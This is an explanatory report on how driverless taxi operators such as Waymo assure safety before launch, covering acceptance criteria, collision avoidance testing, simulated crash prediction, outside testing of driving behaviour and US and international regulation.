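# Safety assurance of driverless taxi services, and the problem of overcautious driving

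## What a driverless taxi service is and what has to be assured

A driverless taxi service carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. The passenger orders a ride on a phone, and the car drives itself through ordinary traffic to the pickup point and then to the destination. Newspapers mostly call the cars robotaxis. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The best-known Chinese operator is Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu.

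Society checks the driver of an ordinary taxi through licensing, medical exams, insurance and, if something goes wrong, the courts. A driverless taxi service runs the same software in thousands of cars, so a flaw in that software affects all of them. The operator therefore has to show that the whole service is safe enough before it carries passengers, and a regulator has to judge whether it is.

### One trip, and the parts behind it

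When someone in Phoenix books a ride home from a restaurant, the app checks that both ends of the trip lie inside the operator's service area. The dispatch software then assigns a free car, which drives to the pickup empty. Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Those miles matter to safety as much as the others, because an empty car can still hit a cyclist.

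Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras. Perception software turns the signals into a list of what is around the car, such as a bus, a cone or a pedestrian at the kerb. Most operators also map lanes, traffic lights and crossings in detail beforehand, and the car works out its position by matching its sensor data to the map. Prediction software then estimates several paths each moving road user might take over the next few seconds, and how likely each path is. The planner compares possible manoeuvres, weighing collision risk against traffic rules, comfort and progress, and passes the best one to the steering and brakes. The software repeats this cycle many times a second.

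Newer designs combine several of these steps in a single neural network. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, warn that such systems are black boxes, so their failures are hard to predict and can occur in routine driving as well as in unusual situations.

People also do much of the work. If a removal van blocks the street and the software finds no acceptable way round, the car can send a query to remote assistance staff, who answer it or suggest a path while the software keeps control of the driving. Waymo has separate Rider Support agents who talk to passengers. If the car cannot move at all, a roadside crew retrieves it. At the drop-off, the software has to find a stretch of kerb where a door can open without hitting a cyclist. The car then takes another booking or returns to a depot, where workers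 charge it, clean it and check its sensors.

### Level 4 and its limits

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the human drives with help and has to watch the road at all times. At Level 3 the system drives, but a human must take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions and handles its own failures without relying on anyone in the car to take over. A Level 5 system would work wherever a human could drive, but none is on sale. Driverless taxis are Level 4. The hardware and software that do the driving are usually called the automated driving system, or ADS.

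Rider-only operation means driving on public roads with no human driver in the car, with or without passengers. The term is more precise than "robotaxi", which companies also use for cars with an employee aboard. In the San Francisco Bay Area, for example, a safety monitor still rode in Tesla's cars in September 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes removing the trained operator as the point at which the company examines the system in most detail, because that person had been a safeguard.

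The "set conditions" of Level 4 make up the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, places, weather and times in which the system is approved to drive. An ODD can grow or shrink quickly. At the end of October 2026 Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, but the cars kept running on surface streets (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). The ODD had shrunk even though the cars and their sensors were the same.

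When a car with a Level 4 system cannot continue because a sensor fails or the software cannot interpret the road ahead, the system has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. SAE's definition is fairly permissive about where the car stops. It can pull off the road into a parking space or stop in its lane.

### Who runs these services in late 2026

Waymo is well ahead in the United States. In early October 2026 it had over 4,000 driverless cars in 15 US markets and was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. Many of Waymo's rides are in California, where state data from Hubbard show 1,528,823 in September, or roughly 357,000 a week. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown from the start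 of September that puts more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix and only dozens in newer places such as Denver. Waymo reports over 270 million miles with no driver up to the end of June 2026, across five metropolitan areas. According to the news site Semafor, cited in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

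Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors aboard and has since removed most of them outside the Bay Area. By September 2026 it also served Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, and claimed one million unsupervised miles. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* notes that Tesla did not say whether any of those miles were testing rather than paid trips. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, started carrying the public in Austin in September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026) reports that it expanded to Dallas, its second city, in November.

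Tesla now has more vehicles than Waymo on Texas's state register, with 1,507 against 1,321 on 17 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Because a registered car may not be carrying passengers, as the article notes, fleet size is a poor guide to a company's operating experience in the state.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a carriage-like vehicle without driver's controls. It needed an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, before it could charge fares. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and paid rides began in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026. The company has carried more than half a million riders, and Los Angeles Times' *Zoox to begin paid rides following first-of-its-kind regulatory approval* (2026) makes it fairly clear that most of them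 rode free.

Baidu (2026) reports that Apollo Go was present in 30 cities in China and abroad as of October 2026, and had driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously, about 240 million miles. This distance is hard to compare with Waymo's, though it appears similar, because Baidu's total does not separate kilometres driven with a safety operator from those driven without one, and the 30 cities include London, where the cars are still being tested. Pony.ai, another Chinese company, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. It aims to have 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year, according to its finance chief, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026).

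### Safe enough by what standard

Every car carries some risk, and a driverless car in traffic with other people does so even when it behaves exactly as its designers specified. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which tries to define the concepts of risk management formally, treats this residual risk as inherent in the product. The industry's standard definition of safety is therefore the absence of unreasonable risk, which means that the remaining risk is judged acceptable. Engineers can check that judgement using acceptance criteria, which are stated tests that a release of the system must meet.

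*Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes a safety case as a formal account of how a company determines that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver, together with the evidence. The top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk (Waymo, 2023). The main UN and European rules on automated driving also use this concept of safety, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025).

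The rival standard is that the cars should be safer than the average human driver. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. It is easy to understand and gives a numerical result, and if driverless cars do crash less than people, waiting for something better means more deaths in the meantime. Waymo makes this kind of claim when it announces that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of road.

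Relying only on a comparison with the average human crash rate has three main problems. First, the average includes drunk, exhausted and texting drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than the sober taxi driver it replaced. Second, a net figure doesn't show who bears the risk. A fleet that halved crashes overall but hit twice as many cyclists would pass. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* criticizes this approach and brings regulatory, legal and wider ethical questions into the decision. Third, serious crashes are so rare that, as Liu and colleagues note, a meaningful estimate from driving alone can take billions of miles, and an operator has to decide whether to launch before its cars have driven that far.

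The two standards overlap, since beating human drivers can be one of several acceptance criteria for absence of unreasonable risk. Both the UN and the European rules take human performance as their baseline. But absence of unreasonable risk requires more than a net improvement on human drivers, and it is vaguer because somebody has to decide what is reasonable. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how a company should build the case for deployment, which leaves a lot to the judgement of the firm that wants to launch.

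### Three places where hazards come from

Waymo classifies hazards as architectural (faulty parts), behavioural (bad driving) or in-service operational (trouble in running the service).

Parts can fail. A brake actuator can stick, a computer can overheat, or a lidar can stop working. Waymo used to call this layer "hardware", according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025). Carmakers have decades of practice with such failures and deal with them through redundancy, diagnostics and component testing.

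A driverless car can drive dangerously even when every part is working correctly. Liu and colleagues base their paper on this problem. In their example, a human driver cuts in ahead of a driverless car. The sensors detect the manoeuvre correctly and the car brakes hard, which avoids one collision but may cause another if the driver behind fails to stop. They also count as dangerous the exposure to risk that a better driver would avoid, such as staying in someone's blind spot for a long time. They want outside testers to judge the car's conduct in traffic as a whole, and they criticise Waymo's scheme because it evaluates the system piece by piece.

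Running the service can go wrong even when no part is broken and the car makes no driving error. A depot worker may leave a sensor dirty. Too few remote staff may be on shift when a hundred cars send queries at once. Passengers fall asleep and do not get out, whereas a human taxi driver would wake them. The Los Angeles Times has reported that sleeping riders are setting off emergency calls and straining first responders.

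A real case can fall into more than one group. In July 2026 Zoox filed a software recall, a formal safety-defect filing whose remedy is a software update, after one of its cars had trouble detecting heavy smoke at an emergency scene, according to Reuters' *Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026). The problem was probably partly a weakness in the equipment and partly bad driving, and the people running the service would have been responsible for getting word of the emergency to the car in time.

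### Caution, rigidity and the stopped car

Driverless taxis annoy other road users by driving conservatively or rigidly. Conservative driving means keeping larger margins or waiting longer than a competent human would in the same situation. For example, a car waiting to turn left across traffic lets two six-second gaps go by while the queue behind it grows. Rigid driving means applying a rule or fixed response where the situation calls for an exception. For example, a car stays behind a delivery van stopped in its lane because passing would mean crossing a solid centre line, even though the oncoming side is empty. Smaller margins would fix the left turn but not the problem with the van, where the software has to recognise that an exception is warranted.

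Both habits tend to end with the car standing still. Stopping often reduces the risk that the car itself will cause a collision, but it can create other risks, which depend heavily on where the car stops. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymo cars stuck between railway crossings and halted at junctions during a power cut. A car stopped in a fast lane is at risk of being hit from behind, and one blocking a fire-station exit can delay a fire engine, endangering people who aren't using the taxi service.

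The American regulator, NHTSA, now treats obstruction by driverless cars as a safety matter. Inland News Today's *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that NHTSA's administrator wrote to developers in July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. When the agency let Zoox start charging fares later that month, it required the company to report inappropriate stops on the road as well as crashes.

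## How an operator decides that a release is ready

Before a launch, the operator has to decide whether a particular version of its service is free of unreasonable risk. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), who all work for Waymo, set out the twelve acceptance criteria that the company uses for this decision in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Waymo claims that no developer had shared this much about its safety process before. The SAE journal version (Favaro, 2026) keeps the same twelve criteria.

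A release is one fixed combination of software, vehicle and operating conditions. The conditions include the cities, the weather and the number of cars, so the same software can be ready for 100 cars in Phoenix but not for 1,000 in a foggier city. Waymo repeats its readiness review for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models.

### The twelve criteria

| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
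|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faulty parts, bad driving and trouble in running the service, and whether engineers have reduced them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car escapes conflicts that other road users start |
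| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Expected rates of improper stops, slowings and strandings |
| Rules of the road | Expected compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Conduct near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations with a high potential for injury |
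| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each reported software bug |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | New problems that appear once the cars are in service |

"Conservative" in the tenth row refers to a pessimistic estimate of harm, not to cautious driving. The criterion closest to overcautious driving is impeded progress.

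The list is long partly because Waymo wants evidence of both the average crash rate and how the car drives in staged situations. An average crash rate is not enough on its own, and staged tests don't show how often the car will meet those situations in traffic. Favarò and colleagues call the choice between the two a false one. Some criteria also check the staff's work more than the car's driving. These are system safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety, which all depend heavily on whether people have completed a process rigorously enough.

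System safety analysis is the most traditional of these. Analysts list hazards and trace each one to its causes, which can be a malfunction, a limit on what the system can do, a gap in the specification or foreseeable misuse. For example, a passenger might open a door while the car is still rolling. The analysts estimate how often that would happen with no safeguard and the worst injury it could plausibly cause. If the resulting risk exceeds the target, engineers write a requirement, perhaps that the door stays locked until the car has stopped, and test that the car meets it.

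*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* names three techniques for analyzing hazards. Fault tree analysis traces an accident back to its causes, while failure mode and effects analysis traces the consequences of a failing part. A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis, looks for dangerous interactions between components, including components that have not failed. Such interactions are probably the most important hazards for driving software and the hardest to list completely. Reviewers judge the criterion by how many of the planned analyses are complete and how thorough they are, so a hazard that no analyst thought of doesn't lower the score.

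Staff first identify the traffic laws that apply and interpret them so that engineers can write testable requirements. The software must then reach minimum scores in groups of test scenarios. For the rules Waymo prioritizes, reviewers also compare predicted performance with a target, which can be a number of events per mile or a success rate per encounter, and examine a sample of individual events. Since these targets are rates, a release can presumably pass even if it occasionally breaks a rule.

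The choice between a per-mile and a per-encounter rate matters a good deal for rare encounters. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and wrongly passes it one time in ten. Its rate of one violation every 100,000 miles sounds low, but it handles only 90% of these encounters correctly.

The high-severity assessment deals with situations where a crash would probably injure someone badly. Reviewers check whether the tests cover the foreseeable situations and how the car performs in them, both when it causes the conflict and when it responds to someone else's mistake. They also estimate how many dangerous situations remain unknown, for instance from the rate at which engineers discover new ones. A falling rate is encouraging, though it could also mean that the cars have been driving in familiar places.

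### Collision avoidance testing

Waymo has described one of the twelve criteria in enough detail to follow from start to finish. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company tests the car's response when another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. The method covers urgent braking and swerving with all equipment working, while other parts of the review deal with broken sensors.

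Engineers begin by choosing scenarios. They use a structured vocabulary for the type of road user, where it starts and ends, its manoeuvre, the traffic signals and the road layout. They combine these elements and discard combinations that cannot produce a conflict or fall outside the ODD. They then check the list against police crash databases and video of human crashes and near-crashes, and add complications such as a steep hill, low sun or a pedestrian hidden behind a truck.

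To prepare for launch in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo started with the scenarios it had built for Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, and looked for what was missing. In its data, scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco than in Chandler. Engineers therefore added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. They also added one in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

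Nobody can test every combination of speed, angle and vehicle colour, so the engineers pick representative cases. They concentrate on conflicts that a good driver might or might not escape, because trivial and hopeless cases don't reveal differences between drivers. They check their selection statistically by varying the reference driver's response time and seeing whether its failure rate changes significantly within each group of scenarios. If the rate doesn't change significantly in a group, they add more scenarios to it.

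The operator then builds the scenarios for simulation. Staff usually act out the conflict on a closed track, using mannequins where a person would be in danger, and record what the car's sensors pick up. Engineers can then alter the positions and speeds of the other road users in the recording to make a collision harder to avoid. For conflicts that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those at high speed or with a tram, engineers generate the sensor data artificially.

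The candidate software then drives through every scenario in simulation. To make the software's reactions realistic, the simulator delays each module by the 95th percentile of the delays engineers measure on the road. Before each launch of driverless operation, staff also run about 70 of the scenarios on a real track with the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does, so that any error overstates the number of collisions.

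Kusano and colleagues compare the result with NIEON, a computer model of a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Researchers fitted its response time to data from human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict arose. In simplified form:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to when the surprise is complete. A car that swerves abruptly into the lane has a short ramp-up time, and people respond to it faster than to one that drifts across. Waymo can lower the constant *a* to make the model respond faster, which makes the test harder. It uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

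Once the NIEON model responds, the test simulates braking only, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. NIEON is therefore better than any human driver in two respects, because it is always attentive and its manoeuvre is chosen with the outcome known. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's error.

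Scoring uses two counts, one of collisions and one of events with a high enough risk of serious injury. A crash between vehicles enters the second count if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for a child on foot and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. To pass in 2022, the software had to at least match NIEON on both counts, within each group of similar scenarios and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall. The grouping prevents a strong result with cars from hiding a weak one with cyclists. In the 2025 description, the minimum passing score varies by group.

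Before the driverless launches in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries, but they don't give its scores. The result applied to 2022 software on roads with speed limits up to 30 mph.

Waymo also checked the scenario library against 419 simulated collisions from road tests in which the car was responding to another road user. The library had no match for 106 of them, about a quarter, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios. The company takes the result as a sign that the library already covered most of what happens. That is true, but a quarter is still a large gap so close to a launch.

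This test penalises extra caution only slightly. If the car brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian and another vehicle then hits it from behind, the method does not cover the second crash, because predicting it would require guesses about how other drivers behave. In one case, a new release scored slightly worse than its predecessor in a group of pedestrian scenarios because it braked earlier and harder, whereas the old one had slowed a little and passed close by. The release still met the criteria, and since its behaviour was more conservative, the reviewers required no further testing. That decision was probably right for the pedestrian, but the other criteria are needed to judge whether it was right for the driver behind.

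### Predicting a crash rate before launch

The scenarios in the collision avoidance library are not weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so a crash rate cannot be calculated from a score on them. The predicted collision risk criterion provides that rate by combining actual collisions with those that, according to simulation, would have happened if nobody had intervened.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes two ways to simulate how new software would drive. In the first, engineers run the software through recordings of earlier drives. This is fast and covers far more miles than test cars could drive with each new version. In the second, the software drives on public roads with a trained employee behind the wheel, and engineers simulate only the moments when that person took over. Waymo calls these counterfactual simulations. It considers the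 second method highly credible because the software under test drove the real car nearly all of the distance.

Suppose a test car approaches a cyclist who is moving out around a parked van, and the employee brakes. Nothing happens on the road. Engineers then rerun the moment with the software still in control. They also have to model what the cyclist would have done, since a person who sees a car bearing down may swerve or stop. If the simulated car hits the cyclist, they record a collision and estimate its severity. The basic calculation is then simple:

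predicted rate = (observed collisions + simulated collisions) ÷ miles driven

As a hypothetical example, 2 observed and 6 simulated collisions over 4 million miles would give a rate of 2 per million miles. Waymo calculates a separate rate for each level of severity and compares it with a human benchmark, adjusted to make the comparison fair. The current version of the criterion also uses near-collisions and the driverless operation of earlier releases. Reviewers then consider how confident they are in the difference between the car and the benchmark, whether the new release performs worse than earlier ones, and how it behaves in specific kinds of interaction.

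The main weakness of crash predictions from simulation is the model of how other road users react. If simulated road users get out of the way too readily, the predicted crash rate falls although the car drives no better. Waymo acknowledged in 2020 that both its model of human reactions and the human benchmark involved considerable uncertainty. By then it had driven more than 20 million miles in self-driving mode but only 74,000 without a human driver, so it had to rely almost entirely on prediction. Waymo can now check its predictions against real crashes where it already operates, but it still needs prediction for a new city, vehicle or type of road.

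### Who signs off, and what the safety case adds

Each criterion has an owner at Waymo, a specialist who proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which in 2020 consisted of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, approves both the targets and the release. All of these people work for the company that wants to launch. Separate reviews check whether the staff who run the service and respond to incidents are ready for what the new release allows.

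The board can approve a release with restrictions. It can leave dense fog out of the ODD, send the release to a few cars first, cap the total miles, or allow more miles in one city than in another. A mileage cap limits how much harm an undetected flaw can do before someone notices it, though it doesn't make any single trip safer.

The committee and the board weigh the twelve results using judgement rather than a formula because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. This is a reasonable way to handle evidence of uneven quality, but an outsider cannot tell how much blocked traffic the board would accept for a slightly lower predicted crash rate, or whether it has ever faced that choice.

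The paper also gives no numerical targets for any of the twelve criteria, on the grounds that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks and first need to agree on what to measure. Waymo fixes or reconfirms its own targets before each review begins, which makes it harder to loosen them for a release that is about to fail. Readers outside the company can learn that Waymo compares strandings with a target rate, for example, but not whether the target is one in a thousand trips or one in a million.

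An operator approves a release by applying the criteria to it. The safety case is the separate argument that these are the right criteria and that a release which satisfies them will pose no unreasonable risk. Its claims branch out from the twelve criteria, with evidence under each.

A team of safety experts writes Waymo's safety case independently of the people who designed or run the methods. The method owners check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* describes a further check that Waymo devised, the Case Credibility Assessment, which examines whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy.

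Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, note that engineers sometimes write safety cases to document decisions they have already made, which is a familiar failing. The group, from the University of Warwick and the British self-driving company Wayve, favours requiring writers to state the strongest objections to their own claims, then either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Waymo's separation of authors from method owners serves a similar purpose, since people are bad at finding flaws in their own work, although both groups still belong to the same company.

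### Other developers and the standards

Other companies have published less about how they approve a release, as far as the reviews of their documents show. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has released a framework for the structure and topics of its safety case. Gatik, a delivery company, has published a framework for having its safety case assessed. Liu and colleagues reviewed disclosures by Waymo, Aurora and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. For driving behaviour, Aurora uses two established kinds of safety engineering, one for faults and one for the limits of a system that is working properly. Cruise's report covered these as well as crash protection, passenger safety and operations. Liu and colleagues found the disclosures limited overall and the details of the test protocols mostly inaccessible. For Tesla, they cited only a series of videos about how the company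 tests its driving software.

Published standards give developers a common starting point:

- ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. A lidar that stops working falls under it.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed. A working lidar that misses a dark object in heavy rain is an example. Engineers call this field the safety of the intended functionality.
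- ISO/TS 5083:2025 brings the two together for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4.
- UL 4600 covers the safety case itself. The company states its goals and argues from evidence that it has met them, and the standard prescribes no particular design process.

A related standard, ISO 34502, offers two ways to set a pass mark for scenario tests. A developer can set a maximum rate for some hazardous behaviour, or require the car to prevent any crash that a competent and careful human would prevent. NIEON follows the second approach, and Waymo's scoring by groups is partly based on the first.

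The industry still has no agreed minimum for how safe a driverless taxi has to be. Chen and colleagues also point out that, for cars that run on a single large neural network, a developer can hardly rely on standards alone to show that the system is safe, because validated standards for the technology are lacking. Two companies could therefore follow the same documents carefully and launch at quite different levels of risk.

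### The Michigan proposal for outside testing

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, described how outside testers could judge a car's driving. Their scheme has two tests, neither of which requires knowing how the software works.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test. It checks basic skills, such as responding when another car cuts in, using cases that range from easy to ones where a crash is barely avoidable. For the cut-in, the testers took 11,701 examples from real driving data and ranked possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake. They skip cases that need no reaction and those where a crash is unavoidable, and sample most densely where the danger is high. Each case runs three times, and the car fails the skill if it collides in any run.

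A car that passes every case gets a certificate with a stated confidence level, which was 95% in the trial. The certificate depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very likely pass slightly different ones too. The harder the case, the smaller the range of similar cases a pass covers. This approach is sensible, but it is a little hard to reconcile with the group's own warning about unpredictable black-box failures.

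The testers also grade the car's caution on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. They count excessive margins as a fault because such margins slow traffic, and because braking earlier or harder than people expect can lead to a rear-end crash, a kind of crash that Waymo's collision avoidance test leaves out.

The second test, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates the car's crash rate. It puts the car into simulated traffic whose drivers make human mistakes, such as failing to notice a neighbouring vehicle. The researchers tuned these mistakes until the simulated drivers crashed about as often as real drivers in Michigan (2.93 crashes per million miles in simulation and 3.00 in reality).

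At that rate a tester would wait a very long time for anything to happen. The simulator therefore picks out the vehicle most likely to hit the car under test and makes it more likely to do something dangerous. A correction then removes the exaggeration from the result:

weight = probability in normal traffic ÷ probability in the test

If a dangerous move happens once in 100,000 chances in normal traffic and once in 100 in the test, a crash that follows from it counts as one thousandth of a crash. The average over many drives then gives an estimate of the crash rate in normal traffic, as long as the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

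Liu and colleagues tried the scheme on Autoware, an open-source driving system popular with researchers. It passed 6 of 14 competencies. When a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, 79% of the runs ended in a collision. In the Driving Intelligence Test it crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. These figures probably overstate the software's performance, because the researchers skipped its perception stage and gave it the exact location of everything around it. The results don't apply to Waymo or any other commercial service, and the researchers expect Autoware to be weaker than those.

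Autoware was mostly overcautious in the skills it passed. It overreacted to 81% of cut-ins, and in 71% of cases it waited several seconds too long after a pedestrian had cleared a crosswalk. But it was dangerous in other situations, which suggests that overcautious software is not necessarily safe.

The simulated traffic also exposed faults that a fixed list of scenarios could easily miss. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around another car and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular position. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. At a junction, Autoware stopped on a green light for a car on the cross street because its prediction software did not account for the red light facing the other driver. Its rigid driving could also be too bold. In roundabouts, it took its right of way even when other drivers were plainly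 not going to yield, and it crashed several times.

The group also tested two of the skills on a test track, using a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. The car passed all ten cases, which are too few to show much except that outsiders can run such a test on a commercial car without the maker's help. To run the Driving Intelligence Test on a real car, however, the researchers fed the simulated traffic directly into Autoware, which they could do because the software is open. An operator of driverless taxis would have to give testers similar access.

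## What regulators require before and after launch

An operator that has approved its own release still needs legal permission to carry passengers. In most of the United States, the company declares that its cars comply with the law, and regulators act later if problems arise. California requires evidence first, and in Europe and China a public authority must approve the vehicle or the service before launch.

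| Where | What the company does before launch | Who decides | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Certifies that the vehicle meets equipment standards, or gets an exemption | The company, unless it needs an exemption | No standard for driving competence yet, but one is planned |
| California | Tests in stages, submits a safety case, then applies to carry passengers | Two state agencies | New driving rules since 28 April |
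| Texas | Certifies that the car can obey traffic law and stop safely | The state, relying on the company's statements | Authorization compulsory since May |
| European Union | Passes an audit and tests of the ADS | A national approval authority | Regulation dates from 2022 and was written for small series |
| UN regulation | Shows a safety management system, a safety case and test results | National approval authorities | Adopted 24 June, not yet in force |
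| United Kingdom | Shows that the car drives as safely as a careful and competent human | The government, with local consent for taxi services | Pilot permits first, full system due in late 2027 |
| China | Moves through staged trials | City governments | Terms differ by city |

### Federal law in the United States

Federal regulators traditionally regulate the vehicle, while the states license the driver and write the traffic laws. That division works badly when the vehicle drives itself. NHTSA's standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and NHTSA does not approve models before they go on sale. None of the standards requires a test of whether an automated driving system can drive, so a company that fits one to a compliant car needs no federal approval to put it on the road.

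A vehicle without a brake pedal or mirrors breaks the equipment standards, so its maker has to ask for an exemption, as Zoox did. The exemption process lets federal officials set conditions on a service in advance, which they cannot do for a Waymo that still has its steering wheel. NHTSA has also been making exemptions easier to get. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes how the agency expanded its exemption programme in April 2025.

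NHTSA now plans to change the standards. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for driverless vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It also wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and create tests to measure them. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, aims to finish these rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, though the first step is only a request for comments. The plan also appears in the national strategy announced on 3 September in the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Manufacturers would presumably still certify their own vehicles, but they would have to certify that the vehicles meet a driving standard.

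Congress has been trying to write a national law since 2017, when the House passed a bill that the Senate never passed. A newer House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case and raise the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. Until such a law passes, NHTSA has to supervise driverless cars with the powers it has over ordinary ones.

### Crash reports

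Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report crashes to NHTSA. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It covers crashes in which the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

The company has five days to report a crash that:

- kills someone or sends someone to hospital
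- involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- sets off an airbag
- leads to a vehicle being towed away.

The company must include less serious crashes in a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that, it must report a crash only if its car was the sole vehicle involved or struck something. For example, if another driver bumps a stationary driverless taxi and does $600 of damage, the operator doesn't have to report it, but it would have to if the taxi had hit the other car.

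The reporting deadline is counted from when the company hears of an alleged crash, even from a news story it has not verified. Late or untruthful reporting can bring penalties of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the parts of a report that outside researchers would probably most like to read: the software version, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the written account of what happened.

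NHTSA's crash-reporting order misses much of how the cars behave because it covers only events with a physical impact. A car that passes a stopped school bus or blocks a fire engine for ten minutes triggers no report if nobody hits anything. NHTSA can still investigate such events, but it has to hear about them some other way. The order also doesn't collect a fleet's total mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

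In 2026 the agency asked for comments on extending and changing this data collection. Consumer Reports (2026) and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade body, responded in May.

### Investigations and recalls

When complaints or crash reports suggest a defect, NHTSA usually opens a preliminary evaluation, asking the company for data and checking how often the problem occurs. If the concern remains, engineers examine it in more depth. The agency can then ask for a recall and, if the company refuses, order one. Most companies file recalls voluntarily before that point. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA.

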